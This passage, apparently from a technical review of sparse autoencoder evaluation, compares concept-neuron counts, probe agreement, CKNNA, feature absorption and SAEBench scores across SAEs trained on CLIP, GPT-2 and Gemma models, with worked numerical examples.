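where d is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. By number of concept neurons, the order of the six SAEs is TopK 64, Matryoshka RW, TopK 256, Matryoshka UW, ReLU 0.003 and ReLU 0.001. By share of zeros, only Matryoshka RW and TopK 256 change places. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about +0.94. Restoring the TopK limit would not change it, because the two TopK SAEs would still be the sparsest.

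The table below gives the correlations for all four scores. The last column leaves out the ReLU SAE with only 8 concept neurons, to check whether this extreme case alone produces the pattern.

| Score compared with the count | Six SAEs | Without ReLU, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | +0.94 | +0.90 |
| FVU | +0.84 | +0.80 |
| Probe agreement | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| CKNNA | −0.31 | −0.30 |

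The positive correlation with FVU means that SAEs with worse reconstruction tended to have more named latents. Probe agreement, which mostly follows reconstruction, fell as the count rose. Choosing among these SAEs by either measure would therefore tend to favour those with fewer concept neurons.

Six SAEs are too few to establish a general rule. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.94 would still occur in 12 of the 720 possible orders, or 1.7 percent. For CKNNA, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.31 would occur in more than half of them. The sign of the CKNNA correlation also depends on the counting rule, and is positive (about +0.26) with only the filter that compares the best match with the second-best. These data therefore show no clear relationship between the count and CKNNA.

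The SAEs differ in design as well as sparsity. Comparing only SAEs of the same design partly avoids this problem. In all three designs, the sparser SAE has more concept neurons: 238 against 134 for TopK, 140 against 125 for Matryoshka and 29 against 8 for ReLU. Sparsity therefore seems to matter within a design, although three pairs are little evidence.

Sparsity can't explain all the differences in concept neuron counts between designs. Matryoshka RW has slightly more concept neurons than TopK 256 despite having about 440 more active latents. The ReLU SAE with λ = 0.003 has less than a quarter as many concept neurons as Matryoshka UW, a much larger gap than one would expect from their shares of zeros. A sparser ReLU SAE would help separate the effects of sparsity and design. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained one with λ = 0.03 and a share of zeros of 0.920, but it is not among the six SAEs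 compared here.

A researcher who also cares about reconstruction could reasonably prefer Matryoshka RW to TopK 64. Matryoshka RW has about 100 fewer concept neurons, but it leaves 0.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2 percent for TopK 64. The count favours TopK 64 because it does not measure what the named latents leave out.

### Why dense codes spread concepts across latents

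The CLIP results show that sparser SAEs had more named latents, but not why. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation by treating both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. The concept "tench" (a fish) is the set of all pictures of tench. A latent corresponds to the set of inputs on which it fires, and a group of latents to the set on which they all fire.

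Suppose a latent fires on 35 percent of pictures and a concept occurs in 4 percent. The latent may fire on every picture that contains the concept, but most of the pictures it fires on don't contain it. If three such latents fire independently, all three fire together on 0.35³, or about 4 percent, of pictures. A dense code can therefore represent the concept as an overlap between latents, even when no single latent matches it.

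To see how many latents real concepts need, Zhang and colleagues ranked latents by how well each one alone identified the concept. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent fires on every example of the concept and nothing else. They then combined the top latents, adding one at a time, and recorded the smallest group that reached the best score. They used images from ten classes and sentences from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars.

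Denser SAEs needed larger groups of latents per concept. Among SAEs with the same expansion factor, the average Spearman correlation between L0 and the size of the best group was 0.76 to 0.82. For the tench class, combining five latents of a ReLU SAE raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. At a similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer latents per concept, and the correlation between width and number of latents was −0.68 for images and −0.40 for reviews. These results agree with Pach and colleagues' finding that both sparsity and width help.

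Whether a concept can have its own neuron also depends on how the concepts are arranged in activation space. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates every example of the concept from everything else. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. In a two-dimensional test with such a concept, one ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405, and seven together reached 0.887. An SAE can therefore represent a concept well without having a concept neuron for it.

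TopK latents are less restricted, because competition with other latents helps determine where each one fires. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ReLU latents, a group of latents gave the best F1 score for 13 of 15 concepts. Across both designs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. This fits the high counts for TopK in CLIP, although those counts were based on decoder directions, not F1.

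A count of concept neurons can also depend on the TopK limit. A TopK latent can match "tench" closely because competing latents keep it from firing on pictures of other fish. Without the limit, which Zaigrajew and colleagues removed in their evaluation, that competition disappears. The latent may then fire on many more pictures, even though its decoder direction, and therefore its name, stays the same.

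Counting single latents can also greatly understate what a dictionary can represent. With 6,144 latents, at most 6,144 concepts can each have their own latent. If a concept can also use a pair of latents, the limit rises to about 18.9 million. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound, since many pairs may never fire together or may have no useful meaning. The case for counting concept neurons is that people find one latent easier to use than a combination, which doesn't require every concept in the network to have its own latent.

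### How much depends on the vocabulary

A latent can only get a name from the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found pairs of latents that shared a name although their images showed different things. For example, of two latents named "bridge", one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those phrases to the vocabulary, without changing the latents, each latent got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the same latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively.

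Adding more words does not always increase the strictest count, because a latent's best match must be at least twice its second-best. Suppose a latent has a cosine of c with "bridge", and "bridge" has a cosine of r with "arch bridge". If the rest of the latent's direction is orthogonal to "arch bridge", the latent's cosine with that phrase is c × r. The latent then passes the filter only if r is 0.5 or less. Adding a close synonym can therefore disqualify a latent, however well the latent matches the original word.

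For example, a latent with a cosine of 0.60 with "bridge" passes if its next-best match is 0.25. Adding a phrase with a cosine of 0.8 to "bridge" would typically raise the latent's second-best match to 0.48, and it would fail. A latent is therefore more likely to pass if its concept's name has no close neighbours in the vocabulary. Counts are comparable only between SAEs that use the same word list, and even then the list may suit one SAE's latents better than another's.

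A latent's name can also be only roughly correct. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words as concepts. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of words starting with it. Only 5 percent of these latents approximately matched their letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept was something like "b near the start". A researcher who named it after the letter would miss this difference. The task is narrow, however, and the SAEs might match other kinds of concept better.

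### Composite latents

Strong sparsity also favours composite latents, which each represent several concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two per object. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one per object. The larger SAE is sparser, but its "blue square" latent no longer separates colour from shape. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report composite latents in CLIP at strong sparsity.

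Composite latents can raise or lower the count of concept neurons, depending on the filters. Suppose the vectors for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, and the composite latent's decoder direction is their sum. Its cosine with each word is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.42. With the threshold alone, the larger SAE has nine concept neurons and the smaller one has six. But each composite's best match is no better than its second-best, so the ratio filter rejects all nine composites and keeps the six simple latents.

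The filter works less well when one part dominates. If the decoder direction is twice "blue" plus "square", the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45. The best match is exactly twice the second-best, so the latent passes and is labeled "blue". The strictest count therefore excludes some composite latents but not all.

Leask and colleagues looked for composite latents in a real SAE by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on its decoder directions. The original SAE, for GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used four on average to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

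Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The parts are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The experiment shows that a latent with a clear name can still consist of simpler meaningful parts, although "Einstein" is a good concept for many purposes.

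### Why no width gives the definitive count

Increasing the width can also split a concept into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE. One fired on letters, another on digits and the third on encoded ASCII text. Whether this counts as one concept or three depends on how finely the researcher divides the subject. The rule limits each latent to one concept but allows several latents to share it. Two latents for different kinds of bridge could therefore add two to the count but only one name from the CLIP vocabulary.

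If wider SAEs only split existing concepts, researchers could correct the count by grouping similar latents. Leask and colleagues tested whether wider SAEs also learn something new, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small with widths from 768 to 98,304. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A latent with new information should reduce the error, while one that repeats existing information should increase it, because the SAE then adds the same information to the reconstruction twice.

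The cosine similarity between decoder directions largely predicted whether adding a latent from the larger SAE would reduce the smaller SAE's error. In GPT-2, latents whose highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce it. Adding all such latents from the SAE of width 1,536 to the one of width 768 lowered the error by almost 10 percent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

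Latents above the threshold mostly overlapped with existing ones, and inserting them worked only when the researchers also removed their counterparts from the smaller SAE. Some were more specific versions of a single counterpart. Others were similar to several latents, as a combination of them would be. A wider SAE therefore contains new concepts, subdivisions of old ones and combinations, and any of these could raise the count of named latents.

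Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. The smaller SAEs were incomplete, and many latents in the larger one could be divided. Reconstruction error does not indicate a natural width at which to stop either. As width increased from 1,536 to 98,304, L0 stayed between about 40 and 44 while the squared error fell at every step, from 2.22 to 1.14.

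These results still allow comparisons between SAEs of the same width. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A difference in counts between two such SAEs is therefore less likely to come from dividing the same concepts differently. It could still come from the vocabulary or from a difference in L0, so a fair comparison must also keep those the same.

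Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. They trained classifiers that could use only a single latent on eight datasets, with labels such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Width affected accuracy differently across the datasets, and no single width was best for all of them.

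## The case for semantic preservation: probes on reconstructions and neighbor similarity

Neither L0 nor FVU depends on what an activation means. Suppose pictures of wolves and huskies differ along only one direction, which holds 0.5 percent of the variance in a model's activations. If an SAE lost that direction completely, its FVU would rise by at most 0.005, a change barely visible on a plot of FVU against L0. Yet no classifier could separate wolves from huskies in the reconstructions. Supporters of semantic preservation therefore want to test directly whether such distinctions survive.

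Zaigrajew and colleagues tested semantic preservation in their CLIP SAEs in two ways. They ran a classifier on the reconstructions, and they used CKNNA to compare neighbors in CLIP's space with neighbors in the SAE's code. The two tests ranked the SAEs quite differently.

### Running a classifier on reconstructions

The classifier is a linear probe. Zaigrajew and colleagues train it to predict an image's class from CLIP's original vector, freeze its weights, and then give it the reconstruction instead. KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities change across all classes:

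$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{\hat p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class c given the original vector, and $\hat p_c$ is its probability given the reconstruction. Probe agreement depends only on whether the most probable class stays the same.

An SAE can do well on top-class agreement and badly on KL divergence, or the reverse. If the probabilities of "wolf" and "husky" change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top class changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If they change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the top class stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.46.

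Neither measure uses the image's correct label, so a reconstruction that corrects the classifier's mistake counts against the SAE. Reconstructions can improve CLIP's performance, as they did for the language model in *ScopeSAE*. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, includes CLIP SAEs whose reconstructions lowered the model's loss when they replaced its original activations. For SAEs with 64 active latents, the improvement was larger in later layers, possibly because the SAEs removed noise.

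Across the six CLIP SAEs, probe agreement falls as FVU rises, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The TopK SAE with k = 64, which has the worst reconstruction, changes the predicted class for 7 percent of images, while the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001 changes it for only 0.5 percent.

We would expect this from a linear classifier. Its score for class c is $w_c \cdot x + b_c$, so a reconstruction error δ changes the gap between the scores for classes a and b by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$. The size of this change is at most $\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. When δ is small, the predicted class can change only for images whose top two scores are nearly tied.

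### Computing CKNNA

Huh and colleagues introduced CKNNA in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) to compare different models. They had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. They considered this too strict because it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. CKNNA counts only pairs that are close neighbors in both representations.

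To compare an SAE's code with the original activations, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every pair of inputs, once for the activations and once for the codes.
2. Subtract from each inner product the input's average inner product with all inputs. This gives $\bar K_{ij}$ for the activations and $\bar L_{ij}$ for the codes.
3. Find each input's nearest neighbors in both spaces. Set $\alpha_{ij}$ to 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbors of input i in both, and to 0 otherwise.
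4. Add up the products for the shared neighbors, then divide by the scores that each representation gets when compared with itself.

As a formula:

$$\mathrm{Align}(K,L) = \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K,K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L,L)}}$$

Suppose four pictures have two-dimensional activations. The first coordinate is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and the second is higher for pictures with snow. An SAE has latents for "animal", "vehicle" and "snow", with decoder directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and a decoder bias of (0, −3). The encoder subtracts the bias, takes the inner product with each of the same directions and applies ReLU. The table lists each picture's nearest neighbor, the other picture with which it has the largest inner product.

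| Picture | Activation | Code (animal, vehicle, snow) | Neighbor by activation | Neighbor by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, −3) | (4, 0, 0) | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf in snow | (4, 3) | (4, 0, 6) | Dog | Car |
| Car in snow | (−4, 3) | (0, 4, 6) | Van | Wolf |
| Van | (−4, −3) | (0, 4, 0) | Car | Car |

Only the dog and the van keep their neighbor. In the original space, each picture has an inner product of 7 with its neighbor, and the averages are zero. In the code, the dog and the wolf have an inner product of 16, and subtracting the dog's average of 8 leaves 8. The same calculation for the van and the car also gives 8. The numerator is therefore 7 × 8 + 7 × 8 = 112.

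For the denominator, comparing the activations with themselves gives 4 × 7² = 196. In the codes, the wolf and the car have an inner product of 36, and each has an average inner product of 26, so subtracting the average leaves 10. Comparing the codes with themselves therefore gives 8² + 10² + 10² + 8² = 328. CKNNA is 112 / √(196 × 328), or about 0.44.

Yet this SAE reconstructs all four pictures exactly, so its FVU is 0 and every frozen classifier produces the same outputs as before. Each latent also stands for one concept. CKNNA is low because latents cannot be negative. In the original space, animals and vehicles point in opposite directions, which contributes −16 to the inner product of the wolf and the car. In the code, that contribution is 0, while the snow they share adds 36, so the wolf ends up closer to the car than to a dog.

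### Why CKNNA does not follow reconstruction on CLIP

Among the CLIP SAEs, better reconstruction also does not always come with higher CKNNA. The ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001 reconstructs almost perfectly but has a CKNNA of 0.822, while the TopK SAE with k = 256 reaches 0.874 even though its FVU is several times higher.

Across the six SAEs, the rank correlation between FVU and CKNNA is −0.35, or +0.15 without the k = 64 SAE, which is worst on both metrics. With so few SAEs, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but both are far from the −0.99 for probe agreement. Probe agreement depends on the reconstruction, while CKNNA depends on the code, and the decoder can reconstruct activations accurately even when their codes have different nearest neighbors than the activations do.

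A CKNNA below 1 is therefore weak evidence that meaning has been lost. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about CKA with inner products. Suppose two networks store the same n features in m dimensions, each along its own random directions. When m is much smaller than n, their CKA is about m/n, even if the features are sparse enough that they can be fully recovered from each network's activations. In the paper's simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair stored its features in fewer dimensions.

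Their formula also applies to an ideal SAE, whose code consists of exactly the true features. If 6,144 uncorrelated features of equal variance lie along random directions in 768 dimensions, the code's expected CKA with its own input is about √(768 / 6,913), or one third. Liu and colleagues did not study CKNNA, and the CLIP scores are much higher than one third. But the calculation shows that separating features can lower a similarity score even when no feature is lost.

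Sparse codes can also make nearest neighbors agree more between models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on many models and found that two models' codes were typically more alike than their original activations. To compare sparse codes, they rely on the overlap between nearest-neighbor lists. They don't interpret CKA-type scores, because non-negative, sparse codes bias the geometry. CKNNA combines the two approaches, selecting pairs by neighborhood and weighting them by inner product.

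CKNNA has an advantage over CKA for comparing SAEs of different widths. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how high similarity scores are for unrelated representations. For CKA, this chance level grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so a wider code could score higher without being more similar. For the overlap between lists of k neighbors among n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is 1 percent with 10 neighbors and 1,001 inputs. The paper's project page lists CKNNA among the scores whose chance level depends on the number of neighbors instead of the width.

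CKNNA values from different studies are still hard to compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding that neighbor overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbors grows in proportion. The formula can also differ, as in Zaigrajew and colleagues' printed version, where the denominator is not limited to neighbors. If their code does the same, even an exact copy of the activations would score below 1.

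### Equal errors that preserve different distinctions

Probe agreement also has a limitation, because a frozen classifier works only in the coordinates of its training data. If an SAE applied the same rotation to every activation, the classifier would probably fail even though no information was lost. Training a new probe on the reconstructions avoids this problem.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, analyzes such retrained probes for every possible set of labels at once. The probes use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. If the rows of X are the activations of n inputs, the probe turns a list of labels y into the predictions $K_X y$, where

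$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The distortion for y is $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X} y\rVert^2$, the squared difference between the predictions from the activations and those from the reconstructions.

Deshpande proves that two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and the same L0 but distort different labels. The proof uses only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both SAEs have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input.

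We train a probe with λ = 0.5 to output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. For an activation of length t, the prediction for the first input is t²/(t² + 1). This is 0.5 with the original activations, 0.69 with the first SAE and 0.5 with the second. The first SAE therefore has a distortion of about 0.037 on these labels, and the second has none. Swapping the labels swaps the distortions. The two SAEs have the same reconstruction error and L0, although each SAE is better for a different task.

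However, the example involves no loss of information. Without the penalty on large weights, a probe would predict both sets of labels perfectly from either reconstruction. The first SAE's prediction of 0.69 is closer to the correct answer than the original 0.5. Distortion, like probe agreement, counts every change in the predictions, including improvements.

Deshpande also trained SAEs to reduce this distortion by adding an estimate of its average over random labels to the usual loss. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande compared three of these SAEs with three ordinary ones that had the same starting weights, training data and sparsity target. The new SAEs had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less distortion on held-out text and very slightly lower reconstruction error. Ordinary training had therefore left distortion that could be reduced without raising FVU.

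The new SAE was clearly better for 67 to 69 percent of random labels, but the ordinary one was clearly better for 9 to 10 percent. Deshpande also put the reconstructions back into GPT-2. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed slightly less with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. On sentences where the model had to choose between two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs.

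Averages can hide such differences in similarity scores too. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) that some popular scores, including CKA, are equivalent to the average agreement between linear probes over a broad range of labels. A high average is reassuring if a researcher has no particular concept in mind, but the concept a study depends on could still be among the distorted ones.

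### Keeping information and concentrating it

The main objection to semantic preservation as a metric is that an autoencoder that copied its input exactly would pass every test, even though its latents would be as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

Requiring a low L0 rules out an exact copy, but it does not solve the whole problem. If w holds the weights of a linear probe and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent j, the probe's score on a reconstruction is

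$$w\cdot\hat x = \sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot d_j) + w\cdot b_{dec}$$

The probe's score is a sum over the active latents, so probe agreement would be the same whether one latent supplied all of the evidence for "wolf" or 64 latents each supplied a little. The SAE would have isolated the concept only in the first case.

Deshpande tested whether preserving more information also concentrates it in a few latents, using one new and one ordinary SAE for Pythia-160m. The two had nearly identical reconstruction error and L0. Deshpande used 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, trained probes on one, two or five selected latents, and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

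The new objective did not improve probe performance. With probes on five latents, the new SAE's average AUROC was 0.004 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower), and its results were better in 29 of the 60 groups of related tasks. Probes on one or two latents did not improve either.

Probes on the full reconstruction and on the full code also showed almost no difference between the two SAEs, so the new one may not have kept more information about these tasks. These results do not support the explanation that it kept more information but spread it over too many latents. The comparison involved only one pair of SAEs with fairly short training, but it does show that lower distortion on random labels need not help with concepts that people have named.

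Kantamneni and colleagues provide clearer evidence that information can be spread across many latents. On Gemma 2 9B, probes on a limited number of SAE latents did worse on average than probes on the original activations. Allowing more latents improved the results, so part of the missing information was in latents that the smaller probes could not use. Probes also did better on SAEs with a higher L0, which counts somewhat against the idea that sparsity alone will gather a concept into a few latents.

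Removing some information from activations can sometimes make the rest easier for probes to find. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a way to remove "quiet" directions from activations before training an SAE. The reduced activations are a less accurate copy of the originals, but on the SAEBench tasks, probes limited to a few coordinates did better with them at both layers and for all four numbers of remaining dimensions. On a second set of tasks, the probes did about as well with the reduced activations as with the originals at one layer and slightly better at the other.

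Supporters of semantic preservation can accept all this and still treat preservation as a minimum requirement. If an SAE gives wolves and huskies the same codes, none of its latents can distinguish them, however clear those latents are. Scores for single latents may not reveal this failure, because they cover only the latents and concepts tested. A researcher could therefore set a minimum for probe agreement and use other criteria to choose among the SAEs that meet it.

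For the CLIP SAEs, a minimum of 98 percent would exclude only the TopK SAE with k = 64, which has the most concept neurons. The other five differ by less than one percentage point, which is probably too little to justify choosing one over another. Excluding the k = 64 SAE might be unfair, because Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated it without its TopK limit. A sensible minimum also depends on the purpose, since losing 7 percent of predictions would matter in an audit of everything CLIP recognizes but may not matter to someone looking for a few clear latents.

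The code can still hold the distinction when an SAE fails this requirement. For example, an SAE could have separate latents for wolves and huskies with the same decoder direction. The reconstructions would then be identical, but a probe on the full code could still separate the two. Any distinction that a linear probe finds in the reconstruction can also be found by a linear probe on the code, because the formula for $w\cdot\hat x$ turns the first probe into the second. Running both probes would therefore show whether the encoder or the decoder lost the distinction.

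CKNNA is less suitable as a minimum requirement, since the SAE in the four-picture example scored 0.44 without losing anything. But it needs no list of classes, whereas probe agreement can set a minimum only for the distinctions the researcher chose to test. For example, a classifier trained on animals and vehicles would not reveal that an SAE could no longer represent written text in a picture.

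## The case for testing latents against labelled concepts

A probe on reconstructions can show that a distinction survived, but not whether any single latent represents it. People who use SAEs usually want such a latent, so that they can detect a concept or remove it without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should test for these abilities directly, and they built SAEBench to do so. They regard a good sparsity-reconstruction frontier as necessary but not sufficient, since small gains on it may not make an SAE more useful.

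Most of these tests start from labelled text. If a dataset records which biographies describe nurses, a researcher can check whether any latent fires on those biographies and few others. The labels provide a correct answer to compare the latent against, which L0 and FVU do not.

### k-sparse probing

The most direct of these tests is k-sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, they follow these steps:

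1. Collect 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens.
2. Run the texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
3. Compare each latent's average on positive and negative examples, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression classifier on those k latents alone.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

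The tests use k = 1, 2 and 5 latents per concept but focus on k = 1, because one latent per concept is easiest for a person to use.

Step 3 is quick but can miss the best latent. Suppose one latent activates at 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, so it separates them perfectly. Another averages 9 on positives and 6 on negatives, with a lot of overlap. The second has the larger difference in means, so a one-latent probe would use it and score worse.

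A high score also does not establish what a latent means. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent with an AUROC of about 0.99 on three different news topics, though a single latent is unlikely to represent all three. Its description was about mathematical and programming notation, and they concluded that it was detecting text length, a quirk of the dataset.

### Feature absorption

A latent can do well at probing and still miss some examples for no obvious reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens starting with "S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

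The "short" latent also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of the probe direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent before zeroing it.

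Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption", and they reproduced it in a small experiment with four perpendicular features. One general feature was present in 25 percent of inputs, and the other three in 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the general one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The general latent no longer fired when the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features.

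This change lowers the sparsity penalty, as do other latents that combine two concepts. The average number of active latents for the two features falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the reconstruction is equally good. The L1 penalty in the experiment also falls, because when both features occur, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent along their sum has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The dictionary with absorption therefore has the better sparsity-reconstruction tradeoff, although its "starts with S" latent is less reliable.

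To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe for each first letter and find the main latents for that letter by k-sparse probing. A letter can have several main latents, because a harmless split into one latent for "l" and another for "L" should not count as absorption. They then look at tokens that the probe classifies correctly but whose main latents supply less of the probe direction than the original activation contains. If the main latents contribute M along that direction and other latents contribute A, the score for the token is

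$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score is 1 for "short", where the main latent does not activate. If the main latents contributed 6 and others contributed 2, the score would be 0.25. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting those with no absorption as 0.

In the listed settings, any active latent with a positive contribution counts towards A, even if the overlap is a coincidence. This should disadvantage dense codes, which have more active latents. Absorption still fell as L0 rose, so the measure is unlikely to have created that trend. Chanin and colleagues' original metric is stricter. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a dominant effect. Using this metric, they also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

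### Tests that change latents

Detecting a concept differs from controlling it, so SAEBench also includes tests that change latents and measure the effect. RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone, for example by making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. A mask trained on other examples determines which latents to copy. The score is the average of the rate at which the target fact changes successfully and the rate at which other facts stay intact.

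Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, train it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They then find the latents most related to gender and set them to zero. To rank the latents, they use

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot p)\,(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-})$$

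Here $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, p holds the weights of a gender probe, and the bracket is the difference between the latent's average activation for the two genders. A latent ranks high only if it both affects the probe and differs between the groups. The classifier then has to identify professions in a balanced set of biographies, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

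$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

$A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.81 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.60.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. The researcher trains a probe for each class, such as dentist or architect, and removes the latents most related to one class at a time. TPP is the average loss of accuracy for the probe of the targeted class minus the average loss for the other probes. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the others' by 0.02, the difference is 0.23. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make good SAEs score below zero.)

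The eighth test in SAEBench is unlearning, which measures whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but keeps unrelated knowledge. The test is meaningful on only one of the existing question sets, because Gemma 2 2B did not do well enough on the others.

### How the SAEBench scores relate

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160m. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The seven designs are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (the nested-dictionary kind), Gated and p-annealing. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-annealing gradually makes the L1 penalty more like a count of active latents.

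The table summarises the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The last column applies to L0 values up to about 200, the range that researchers normally use.

| Test | Effect of a higher L0 | Result for Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Behind TopK and BatchTopK |
| Automated interpretation | Often worse | Not the best |
| One-latent probing | Often best at moderate L0 | Best or close to it |
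| Absorption | Less absorption | Best |
| RAVEL | Better | Best |
| SCR | Often best at moderate L0 | Best |
| TPP | Better | Best |

The frontier did not reliably rank the better designs. A researcher who chose by it alone would reject the design that did best on most of the other tests. Gated SAEs also recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but have more absorption. The frontier was still useful for identifying a weak design, since the ReLU design recovered the least loss and also did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

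Matryoshka SAEs probably have low absorption because their dictionaries are nested, so an early latent for "starts with S" cannot stay inactive on "short" while a later, more specific latent represents it. Nesting also makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate at a given L0.

Although the evaluation covered many SAEs, the evidence for Matryoshka's advantage comes mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and is clearest at the largest width. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no better than other designs, and on Pythia-160m its advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. This is plausible, but the advantage might also depend on the model or layer.

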